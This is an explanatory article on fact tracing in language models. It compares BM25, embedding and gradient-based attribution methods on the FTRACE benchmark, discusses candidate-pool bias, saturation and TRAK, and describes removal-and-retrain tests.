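# Testing fact tracing in language models: small candidate pools and full pretraining corpora

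## What fact tracing asks and how its results are scored

Fact tracing is the search for the training texts from which a language model learned a given fact. A language model learns almost everything it can state about the world from its training text, often hundreds of billions of words, but the finished model contains no record of which document contributed what. Models also make false claims, and anyone who wants to correct one has reason to look for its source. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) proposed the task under this name and introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it.

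Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) give the example (Carleton College, country, USA) in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. To test whether a model has learned this fact, they turn the triple into a prompt, "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and check whether the model continues with "USA" or another accepted name for the country. The prompt and answer together form the query. A tracing method is any procedure that scores training texts by their connection to that answer, and researchers test the method by checking which texts it ranks near the top.

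It is not obvious which texts ought to be there. Suppose the training data contained an encyclopedia entry calling Carleton a private college in the United States, a news item placing it in Northfield, Minnesota, a table of American college sports results that includes Carleton, and a web directory that never mentions Carleton but repeats "located in the following country: USA" for two hundred other institutions. Any of these could have pushed the model towards "USA", but only the encyclopedia entry states outright that Carleton is in the United States.

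### Support and influence

A text supports a fact if it states or entails the fact. A reader can judge this without access to the model. Several papers call the search for such texts "attribution", which is confusing because "training data attribution" is also the name of the research field. "Supporting passage" is a clearer term.

It is not always clear whether a sentence supports a fact. Akyürek and colleagues took their labels from TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts annotated with the facts that each sentence expresses. These labels mostly capture literal statements. For example, a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu usually doesn't count as support for the fact that he was born in Hawaii, even though Honolulu is in Hawaii.

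Influence is the effect that training on a text has on the model's probability of giving the answer, whether or not the text states the fact. The direct way to measure it is to delete the text, retrain the model from scratch and compare the probabilities. Doing this for each text is too expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, estimate that making one 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Chang and colleagues therefore use a less expensive substitute, the tail-patch score. They give the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved text, record the change in the answer's probability, and average this change over the top ten results for each query. The score measures the effect of training on a text once more at the end, which is not quite the same as the effect of leaving it out of training.

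A text can have either property without the other. If the model had already learned Carleton's location from earlier documents, one more encyclopedia entry would support the fact but have almost no effect on the model. A possible example of the reverse comes from Chang and colleagues, who traced a model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. Their method ranked highest a biography of a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The biography contains no evidence about Shumye's death. They suggest that the model may have guessed from the association between names and nationalities, in which case a text about another Alemayehu could plausibly have contributed to the answer.

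So a ranking can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Someone checking whether an answer is true needs passages that support it, but someone choosing which training data to remove so that the model stops giving the answer needs the influential passages, which may look irrelevant to a human reader.

### Three families of tracing method

The oldest family counts shared words. Its standard member is BM25, a search formula that does not use the language model at all. Leaving out a constant that Akyürek and colleagues add, the score of a training text *z* for a query *q* is

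$$\text{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f(z,t)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L(z)}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f(z,t)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. *N* is the number of training texts and *N<sub>t</sub>* the number that contain *t*, so the logarithm gives rare words more weight. The count *f(z,t)* is how often the word occurs in the text, and *L(z)*/*L*<sub>avg</sub> compares the text's length with the average. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> sets how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and the constant *b* sets the penalty for long texts. For the Carleton query, most of the score comes from "Carleton" and almost none from "the".

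Another family of methods compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Akyürek and colleagues compute them by averaging the traced model's internal states as it processes the text. They then score a training text by the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Chang and colleagues instead use a separate embedding model called Gecko, whose rankings, like BM25's, don't depend on which language model is being traced. Embedding similarity is a guess about influence, with less theory behind it than the gradient-based methods have.

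Gradient-based methods start from the training procedure itself. Write *θ* for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *L(z,θ)* for the loss on a text, which is low when the model gives that text a high probability. The gradient ∇*L(z,θ)* is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. In the simplest form of training, a step on *z* moves the parameters a small distance *η* against the gradient:

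$$\theta' = \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

To a first approximation, the effect of this step on the query's loss is

$$L(q,\theta')-L(q,\theta)\approx-\eta\;\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The dot on the right is the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive value means that training on *z* lowers the loss on the query and makes the answer more probable, and a negative value means the opposite.

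*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) turned this into a method called TracIn, which adds up the dot products at several checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. The earlier checkpoints matter because the gradient for a text nearly vanishes once the model predicts that text well, an effect called saturation. A text that the model learned from early in training can therefore score close to zero if the score uses only the finished model. Checkpoints still only sample the training run, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, relying on a selected few may make the estimate less accurate.

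Raw dot products also reward sheer size. Take a model with two parameters and a query gradient of (2, 1). A short text with gradient (3, −1) gets a dot product of 5. A long, rambling text with gradient (30, −40) gets 20 and wins, although its gradient points mostly somewhere else. The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine:

$$\cos(z,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(q,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

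Now the short text scores 0.71 and the long one 0.18. Chang and colleagues found that without this division, their searches often returned long texts unrelated to the query. However, the cosine no longer estimates how large the change in loss would be.

An older and heavier calculation is the influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. A dot product covers a single training step. The influence function estimates how the query's loss at the end of training would differ if *z* had counted slightly more throughout:

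$$\mathcal{I}(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

*θ̂* is the parameters at the end of training, and the raised ⊤ indicates a dot product between the list on its left and what follows. *H* is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse gives extra weight to directions in which the loss on the other training data barely changes, because a single text can move the parameters further in those directions. In this sign convention, a negative value means that the text helped, because giving it more weight lowers the query's loss. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* texts should change that loss by about −𝓘/*n*.

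The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is false for neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the predictions on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where the assumption holds. They removed training images one at a time, retrained, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the real ones. Size is also an obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has *p*² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of *p*³ operations. Akyürek and colleagues judged even the approximate versions too computationally demanding for a model of 580 million parameters and used gradient cosines instead.

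In one of their examples, the families make different errors on the query "Mishal Husain works for", whose answer is "BBC". All three methods gave the same top result, a supporting sentence about Husain taking over as word pronouncer on a BBC spelling programme. Lower in the rankings, BM25 returned a sentence about an unnamed man who "now works for the BBC", the embedding method returned one about the BBC sitcom *The Vicar of Dibley*, and the gradient-based method returned one about a Pakistani physicist whose surname is Husain.

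Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured this kind of disagreement across twelve methods, five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. They count methods that use internal states and methods that use external embeddings as separate families. Methods within a family agreed moderately in how they scored the training data. Agreement between families was low and varied by task, but changed little between models. They conclude that the families capture only partly overlapping notions of influence, so swapping one family for another may change what a test measures.

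### MRR and Recall@k

Most experiments score support with two numbers. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is one divided by the rank of the first supporting passage, averaged over queries. Recall@k measures how well the top *k* results cover the supporting passages, and papers compute it in two ways. Chang and colleagues report the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. Other papers report the share of each query's supporting passages that are in the top ten, averaged over queries.

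Three invented queries show the difference:

| Query | Ranks of its supporting passages | 1 ÷ first rank | Any in the top 10? | Share in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1.000 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| B | 3, 12, 40, 95 | 0.333 | yes | 1 of 4 |
| C | 20 | 0.050 | no | 0 of 1 |
| Average | | MRR = 0.461 | Recall@10 = 0.667 | Recall@10 = 0.417 |

The same rankings thus give a Recall@10 of 0.67 or 0.42, depending on the definition. The gap can be far wider. In one test by Akyürek and colleagues, 99.5% of a gradient-based method's top ten results supported the fact, and its Recall@10 was 8%. Each fact had dozens of supporting examples, and ten places cannot hold dozens of texts. (They print their scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where Chang and colleagues use 0 to 1.)

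MRR depends almost entirely on the very top of the list. If query A's best passage slipped from rank 1 to rank 2, the MRR in the table would drop from 0.461 to 0.294. If query C's passage instead fell from rank 20 to rank 200, the MRR would drop only to 0.446. Neither MRR nor Recall@k measures influence, so a method that found the most influential texts in the corpus would score zero on both if none of those texts stated the fact.

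### Candidate pools

The candidate pool is the set of texts that a method must rank for a query. Texts in the pool without a support label are distractors. Ideally the pool would contain everything the model trained on, which would make the test a full-corpus search. BM25 can easily search a full corpus because it uses an index of words to select which texts to score.

A gradient has one number for each model parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 8 billion numbers for every training text. Akyürek and colleagues used about 15 minutes of GPU time per query on a few hundred texts. At that rate, a million texts would take roughly a month for one query. They used small pools instead of compressing the gradients, because a bad result might then have come from the compression rather than the method. Each pool held all the supporting passages for the query and about 300 distractors. Chang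 and colleagues compressed the gradients to 65,536 numbers per text, which let them rank 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and later a whole training corpus. Their index for that corpus still took up 87 terabytes.

Using a smaller pool that keeps every supporting passage can raise a method's MRR but never lower it, because removing distractors never pushes a supporting passage down the ranking. In the table above, query C's supporting passage ranks below nineteen distractors. If the pool had included only five of those distractors, the passage would have ranked sixth. MRR would have risen to 0.5, and Recall@10 under the any-in-the-top-ten definition would have risen from 0.667 to 1, with no change in the method.

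### Models with published training data

Fact tracing requires the texts that the model trained on. A web search finds many pages that place Carleton College in the United States, but a given model never trains on most of the web. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in preparing one large corpus, the first stage of the web pipeline alone removed 84% of the crawled material by size. A gradient-based method also gives a score to any text, including text that the model never trained on. For such text, the score predicts what training on it would do, but does not show where the model's answer came from.

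In a small experiment, researchers know what the model was fine-tuned on because they choose the texts and do the fine-tuning themselves. To trace facts from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, they need a fully open model, one whose developers release the training data along with the weights. Many popular downloadable models, including the Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen models that Soldaini and colleagues list, come without their training data.

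Pythia is the older of the two model families that appear most often in this work. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained its 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public data in a fixed order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. The data is the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English text that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (*The Pile*, 2021) assembled from 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, court opinions and computer code. By Pythia's count, the Pile contains 334 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so roughly a tenth of the Pile may not have been used. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge anyone studying the effect of the data to use their tool for reconstructing the exact training batches. The other half of the models trained on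 a version without near-duplicates, which has 207 billion tokens, and went through it about one and a half times.

OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its first corpus, Dolma, has about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents, and some four-fifths of it is web pages. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on a sample of 2 trillion tokens, so a text's presence in Dolma does not prove that OLMo trained on it. They also released what is needed to rebuild each training batch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced successors of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on new data. For the next generation, Ettinger and colleagues published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it for pretraining, which is what a tracing study has to search.

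These models differ greatly in ability, which limits how far a result on one applies to another. The largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026). Olmicro is meant to update Pythia's approach and includes five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 checkpoints and all the training data.

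The early fact-tracing tests took their sentences from Wikipedia, which is a small part of both the Pile and Dolma. It makes up 1.5% of the Pile, even though the Pile's makers count it three times. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up about 0.14% of Dolma.

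## FTRACE: fine-tuning on Wikipedia abstracts and reranking about 300 distractors

Testing a tracing method requires a record of which texts the model learned each fact from. No such record exists for pretraining, so Akyürek and colleagues found facts that a pretrained model could not state, fine-tuned the model on sentences expressing those facts, and checked whether each tracing method could find those sentences. Their benchmark, FTRACE, has one dataset of real facts, FTRACE-TREx, and one of invented facts, FTRACE-Synth.

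### Turning Wikipedia sentences into training examples

For the real facts, the training texts are the annotated Wikipedia sentences in TREx. For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues hid either the subject or the object and trained the model to fill the gap. The sentence about Mishal Husain and the BBC spelling programme therefore appears in one version without "BBC" and in another without "Mishal Husain". Sentences that express several facts have more versions. The full set contains 1,560,453 masked examples, made from somewhat under half a million sentences.

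The 31,479 queries, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", come from LAMA, a collection of short template sentences for testing what language models know. Each query has 83 supporting examples on average, counting different maskings of the same sentence separately. Masking one fact leaves the sentence's other facts readable, so the evaluation scores whole sentences, giving each the highest score of any of its maskings.

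TREx's annotations are partly automatic, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that some are wrong. For example, the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" has the answer "piano", but the supporting sentence says that the composer wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano and does not directly state that he played it.

The same query shows how the scoring works. Akyürek and colleagues list the top three results of each method:

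- BM25 returned three maskings of the supporting sentence, which count as one sentence at rank 1.
- The embedding method put two women named Leighton, an artist and a film actress, above the supporting sentence. Its reciprocal rank is 1/3.
- The gradient-based method returned sentences about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road. Its reciprocal rank is at most 1/4.

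### Choosing facts that the model learned from fine-tuning

These experiments use mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, its top three predictions included the right answer for 24.3% of the queries. This rose to 47.42% after 60,000 steps of fine-tuning on the TREx examples.

If the model could already answer a query before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning sentences did not teach it the answer, so we shouldn't expect a tracing method to rank them highly. The main test therefore uses only queries for which the right answer was missing from the model's top three guesses before fine-tuning and was its first guess afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues averaged the results over three random samples of 200 such queries.

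This filter is sensible but imperfect. A model can fail a query while still giving the right answer a probability of, say, 10%, and it is unclear whether such a model knows the fact. Fine-tuning also gives the model a lot of practice at filling single gaps in sentences, so some of its new answers may come from that practice and not from a sentence that states the fact.

### The four-part pool

Computing gradients for all 1.56 million examples for every query was too expensive, so each method only had to rank a candidate pool. Akyürek and colleagues built the pool for a query from four sets:

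- all the examples labelled as supporting the fact;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest in the whole training set;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query;
- 100 random examples of any kind.

The BM25 set provides distractors that share words with the query. The same-answer set is included because gradient-based methods tend to retrieve texts whose missing word is the same as the query's. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. For the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", whose answer is "Maryland", the gradient-based method's second result was a list of states in which something "is found", with "Maryland" as the missing word.

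These pools usually have slightly fewer than the 300 distractors per query that papers often report, because some of BM25's top 100 examples support the fact. Some of the examples with the same answer may support it too.

### Why losing in the pool means losing everywhere

Using a pool could have made the results meaningless, but Akyürek and colleagues found an argument that rescues part of them. The pool contains every supporting example, so for any method *m*, using it in place of the full training set can only raise the MRR:

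$$\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(m)\;\ge\;\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(m)$$

BM25 is a special case because its own top 100 results are all in the pool. The top of its ranking is the same in the pool as in the full training set, so its two scores are practically equal. If a method scores below BM25 in the pool, then

$$\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(m)\;\le\;\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(m)\;<\;\text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(\text{BM25})\;\approx\;\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(\text{BM25})$$

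and it would also lose to BM25 in a search of the full training set.

Akyürek and colleagues call BM25's pool results exact, but this is not strictly true of its MRR. If BM25's first supporting example ranks 5,000th in the full set, it might rank 150th in the pool. But 100 of the examples above it would still rank above it in the pool, so its reciprocal rank is below 0.01 in both cases. Several of those 100 examples may be maskings of one sentence, which makes the possible error larger. Even if they came from only 30 sentences, BM25's MRR on the real facts would be wrong by less than one point out of 100.

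### Results on real facts

BM25 had the highest MRR by about ten points. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ± figures show the variation across the three samples.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 ± 1.50 | 60.89 ± 2.31 |
| Gradients, pretraining checkpoints | 62.38 ± 1.99 | 57.54 ± 1.25 |
| Gradients, fine-tuning checkpoints | 48.56 ± 4.40 | 56.02 ± 0.67 |
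| Embeddings, pretrained model | 60.59 ± 1.13 | 54.91 ± 0.32 |
| Embeddings, fine-tuned model | 64.29 ± 1.32 | 57.89 ± 1.38 |
| Gradients + embeddings, pretrained | 67.66 ± 0.22 | 61.59 ± 1.35 |
| Gradients + embeddings, fine-tuned | 58.52 ± 3.83 | 61.72 ± 0.08 |
| Any example with the same answer | 14.50 ± 0.95 | 10.32 ± 1.54 |

The combined methods add the gradient and embedding scores. The last row is a sanity check that gives every example with the right answer the same score and ignores everything else.

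The upper-bound argument implies that none of these gradient or embedding methods would have beaten BM25's MRR on the full training set. The comparison also favored these methods, because Akyürek and colleagues tried many combinations of the model's layers and reported the best, but left BM25 at its default settings.

The scores are much closer on recall@10. The combined methods score slightly higher than BM25, but the difference is smaller than the variation in BM25's own score. BM25 would score the same on the full set, while the other methods' scores could only fall, so BM25 may well be ahead on this metric too, though results from this pool can't confirm it.

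The choice of layers suggests that the embedding method worked partly by matching words, as BM25 does. It worked best with the output of the model's first layer, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector without considering the surrounding words. An average of such vectors mostly reflects which words a text contains. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from similarity of vocabulary. The gradient-based method also worked best with the first layer, but that layer's gradient contains information about context because it depends on all the layers above.

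Small technical choices changed the gradient scores substantially. With pretraining checkpoints, using dot products instead of cosines lowered MRR by 33 points. Including the marker that ends each answer in the loss lowered it by 25 points, even though the marker carries no factual information. This is probably because mT5 learned in pretraining to fill several gaps at a time, so it assigned a low probability to the text ending after one answer. With fine-tuning checkpoints, including the marker raised MRR by about 5 points. Effects of this size are larger than the gap between BM25 and the best combination, so a gradient-based method's poor score may be due to a single setting.

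### What a win in the pool would not show

If a method had beaten BM25 in the pool, it might still have lost on the full training set, because its pool score is only an upper bound on its full-set score.

The drop can be large. Suppose a gradient-based method scores one in every thousand training examples, or about 1,560, above the supporting sentence. A random sample of 100 will contain none of them about nine times out of ten. If the BM25 and same-answer distractors score below the supporting sentence too, it ranks first in the pool but somewhere past 1,000th in the full set, depending on how many sentences the 1,560 examples come from. Its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to less than 0.001. BM25 can't benefit like this because the pool contains all the distractors it ranks highest, whereas the pool contains only a sample of the distractors that other methods might rank above the supporting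 sentence.

For the same reason, the pool cannot reliably rank gradient and embedding methods against each other. One method may rank the supporting sentence first in the pool and another may rank it second. But if the first method scores a thousand sentences outside the pool above the supporting sentence and the second scores none above it, the second will do better in a full search. The embedding method's lead over the gradient-based method, 64.29 to 62.38, is therefore very weak evidence that it is better at fact tracing. Chang and colleagues saw the MRR of one gradient-based method, TRAK, fall from 0.401 in a pool of this kind to 0.001 among 19.6 million sentences.

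A gradient-based method beat BM25 on both MRR and Recall@10 in a later variant of the benchmark. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to BLOOMZ-560m, an instruction-following model, and rewrote LAMA's templates as questions, such as "Where was X born?". Their method extends the influence function to connect a fine-tuned model's answer to pretraining texts.

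The method's lead depended on the damping, a small constant added to the Hessian to make it safe to invert. The method led with a damping of 10<sup>−6</sup> or 10<sup>−8</sup>, but at 10<sup>−4</sup> it did little better than a plain dot product of gradients. It is also less clear in this version whether the supporting sentences taught the model anything. Bao and colleagues checked that the model's pretraining data contains 96.81% of the objects in the facts, but the data could contain "Paris" without containing a particular sentence about someone's birth there.

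### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues' main explanation for the weak gradient scores is saturation, the near-vanishing of a text's gradient once the model predicts the text well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show where it comes from. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss is −log *p*. They compare it with another loss, the negative log-odds, and find that the two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

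$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The factor in front of the gradient on the right approaches zero as the model becomes confident, though the gradient itself does not. The factor is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and 0.001 when *p* is 0.999. A sentence that the model has learned thoroughly therefore has a tiny gradient, even if the model learned the fact from it.

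Cosine similarity only partly solves this. If the answer is a single token, dividing by the gradient's length cancels the factor. If the answer has several tokens, those the model still predicts poorly dominate the gradient over those it has already learned.

Saturation is a particular worry with FTRACE-TREx because mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model had already seen the facts, often in very similar sentences, before fine-tuning. The query filter removes facts that the model could already state but keeps facts it had only half learned. For those facts, fine-tuning may have added only the last small improvement, and the rest of the credit would belong to many pretraining texts, none of which are in the pool. When Yu and colleagues retrained a smaller mT5 model without the supporting examples for 50 facts, it still gave most of the answers.

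Akyürek and colleagues see signs of saturation in a surprising result. All queries in the main test are about facts the model learned to state during fine-tuning, yet the gradient-based method did much better with checkpoints from pretraining (62.38) than from fine-tuning (48.56). This makes sense if most of the learning had happened earlier.

The saturation explanation fits less well with a second test, in which Akyürek and colleagues used queries that the model had learned to answer during pretraining. Saturation should be worse for these facts by the time fine-tuning starts, so the fine-tuning checkpoints should do especially badly. They did better, with an MRR of 64.18 against 54.45 for the pretraining checkpoints. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of queries, because facts learned in pretraining have about 2.5 times as many supporting examples. But both of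 these scores come from the same group, so this difference does not explain the reversal. The formula shows that the gradients do saturate, but how much of BM25's lead this accounts for is an open question.

### Invented facts

FTRACE-Synth uses invented facts, so the model can't have learned them in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues created 5,000 entities, each identified by a number, and connected them at random using 37 relations from TREx. A typical fact is that one numbered entity was born in another. Because the connections are random, the model can't infer one fact from others.

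The dataset also makes it harder to match words by giving each entity four names and each relation two wordings. Entity number 4 can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV", and "was born in" can appear as "birth place is". It contains 50,000 facts and 3,190,000 masked examples, each expressing two facts. The pretrained mT5 answered none of the queries correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 81% correctly.

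This time BM25 lost. Precision@10 in the table is the percentage of the top ten results that support the fact.

| Method | MRR | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| Embeddings | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| Any example with the same answer | 36.47 | 30.43 |

These scores are averages over two samples of 200 queries. The gradient-based method ranked a supporting example first for every query. However, the gradient and embedding scores are again only upper bounds, and because they are now the higher scores, they don't show which method would do best on the full set of 3.19 million examples. The pools were also fairly easy, since each fact has 62 supporting examples on average. In a pool of roughly 360 candidates, even a random order would have an MRR of about 36.

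The experiment shows that gradients can pick out the right texts when the fact is new and the distractors are few. It doesn't show why the result differs from the one on real facts, because the two datasets differ in several ways at once. The invented facts are free of saturation, but they also put BM25 at a disadvantage, because it splits text at spaces and so treats "entity-3300" and "MMMCCC-entity" as unrelated words, although they name the same entity. Changing one of these things at a time would be a fairer way to find the cause.

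For the real facts, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by rewording the LAMA queries with a paraphrasing model and running BM25 again. The share of queries for which BM25's first result supported the fact fell from 83% to 62%, and its precision in the top ten fell from 66% to 48%. So part of BM25's success on FTRACE-TREx comes from queries that share their wording with Wikipedia, though it still ranked a supporting text first for most of the reworded queries.

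### FASTTRACK's larger pool

The paraphrasing test comes from the study that introduced FASTTRACK, a different kind of tracing method that asks a language model whether a training text supports a given fact. Judging every text for every query would take too much computation, so the method first groups similar texts into clusters and has GPT-4 write keywords for each cluster. For each query, it selects the clusters with similar keywords and gives their texts to the language model in batches of 15. The model marks each text 1 if it supports the fact and 0 if not.

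Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 random queries from FTRACE-TREx. All the queries shared one pool of 10,000 examples, which contained the supporting examples for every query plus random others. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when a method returns all the supporting texts and nothing else. FASTTRACK scored 0.72, BM25 0.40, the gradient-based method 0.02 and the embedding method 0.01.

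The larger pool may not be the only reason the gradient and embedding methods did so much worse, because other things changed too. Chen and colleagues drew their queries from the whole dataset, so the queries included facts that mT5 could already predict before fine-tuning and facts that it still could not predict afterward. They also computed gradients from a single fine-tuning checkpoint. The pool is less like a real corpus than its size suggests, because at the benchmark's average of 83 supporting examples per query, the supporting examples for 100 queries would make up most of the 10,000 examples in the pool.

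FASTTRACK's high score measures only how well it finds texts that state a fact. Like BM25, the method does not use the model whose answer it is tracing, so it cannot determine whether those texts influenced the model.

GPT-4's errors also show the limits of the labels. For the query "President of the Executive Yuan is a legal term in ___", with the answer "Taiwan", GPT-4 rejected a text that TREx labels as supporting because it did not connect that title with the "Premier of Taiwan". It also rejected a text about a Taiwanese vice president that TREx labels as supporting, but Chen and colleagues think this label is probably wrong.

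They did check labels by hand for 100 queries, but in a second dataset, VitaminC, which consists of claims and evidence from Wikipedia revisions. They searched for supporting evidence themselves because the original labels may miss some. FASTTRACK scored 0.91 on those queries and BM25 scored 0.55. When they enlarged the VitaminC pool from 10,000 to 100,000 texts by adding irrelevant ones, the scores fell only to 0.88 and 0.53.

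## Removing the retrieved abstracts and retraining

The labels in these benchmarks identify texts that state a fact, but a model may have learned the fact from other texts. A more direct test is to delete the texts that a tracing method ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether it still gives the answer. The need to retrain is the best reason to keep test collections small, because it is practical to fine-tune a small model on short examples hundreds of times.

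On FTRACE-TREx, the procedure goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on all the training examples, and choose some facts that it can state afterwards but could not state before.
2. Have a tracing method rank the training examples for each chosen fact.
3. Delete the highest-ranked examples.
4. Go back to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the remaining examples with the same settings.
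5. Query the new model about the chosen facts and measure how far its accuracy has fallen.
6. Repeat the last two steps with other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

Deleting texts for many facts at once takes much less training than measuring the effect of each text separately, because the effect of one text is easily lost in the random variation between training runs. *LoRIF*, a 2026 study of scalable tracing methods, describes a test of single texts in its appendix on retraining. The test covered only 50 texts but took 2,550 training runs, 50 on the full data and another 50 for each text, with that text removed.

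This test takes too much compute to use with full pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Yu and colleagues' comparison of tracing methods, described below, took about 260 fine-tuning runs. The same number of Olmo 3 pretraining runs would cost roughly $550 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 15 days to train on eight GPUs, so 260 runs would take more than ten years on the same GPUs.

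Retraining from scratch is practical for very small models. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) did this with a model trained on 2 million tokens of literature and tested only four generated sentences.

### How TRAK scores a text

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a gradient-based method and used retraining to test it on FTRACE-TREx. The method approximates the model with logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians have a good formula for the effect of deleting one training example.

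TRAK starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. If the answer has several tokens, TRAK adds up their log-odds. Near the end of training, it approximates this quantity as a linear function of the model's parameters. Under this approximation, the model behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the log-odds.

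These gradients have one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. Write *φ(z)* for the shortened gradient of a training text, *φ(q)* for that of the query, and *Φ* for the table of shortened gradients of all the training texts. For a single model, the score is

$$\tau(z,q)=(1-p_z)\;\phi(q)^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(z)$$

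The matrix in the middle takes the place of the inverse Hessian in the influence function. It gives less weight to directions common among the training gradients. Suppose the shortened gradients have two entries and *Φ*<sup>⊤</sup>*Φ* has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a query (1, 1), a text with gradient (5, 0) has a dot product of 5, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. But before the factor in front is applied, their scores are 5/10,000 = 0.0005 and 1/100 = 0.01.

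The factor 1 − *p<sub>z</sub>* is the one behind saturation, so it reduces the score of a text that the model already predicts well.

Finally, TRAK averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. In tests on image classifiers, Park and colleagues compared TRAK's predictions with the outputs of models they had retrained on random halves of the data. The correlation was about 0.5 when TRAK averaged over 100 models, but only about 0.1 when it used one.

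### The 2023 removal test

Park and colleagues used mT5-small (300 million parameters) and first ran the usual ranking test with about 300 distractors per fact. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42, TracIn 0.09 and BM25 0.77. TracIn was a weak baseline here. Akyürek and colleagues had reported much higher scores for their tuned version on a larger model, and even their sanity check, based only on whether the answer matches, had scored 0.145.

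The removal test used 50 facts. For each method, it removed the 500 training examples ranked highest for each fact. Many examples ranked highly for several facts, so the total for each method was below 25,000. Another version of the test removed all the examples labeled in the benchmark as supporting the 50 facts. The accuracy figures are averages over eight retrained models.

| Examples chosen by | MRR | Examples deleted | Drop in accuracy |
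|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.42 | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 18,146 | 10% |
| Benchmark labels | – | 10,780 | 12% |

Removing the abstracts retrieved by TRAK lowered accuracy the most, although TRAK was much worse than BM25 at finding the labelled examples. More surprisingly, the models still answered 88% of the queries when retrained without any of the examples that were supposed to have taught them the answers.

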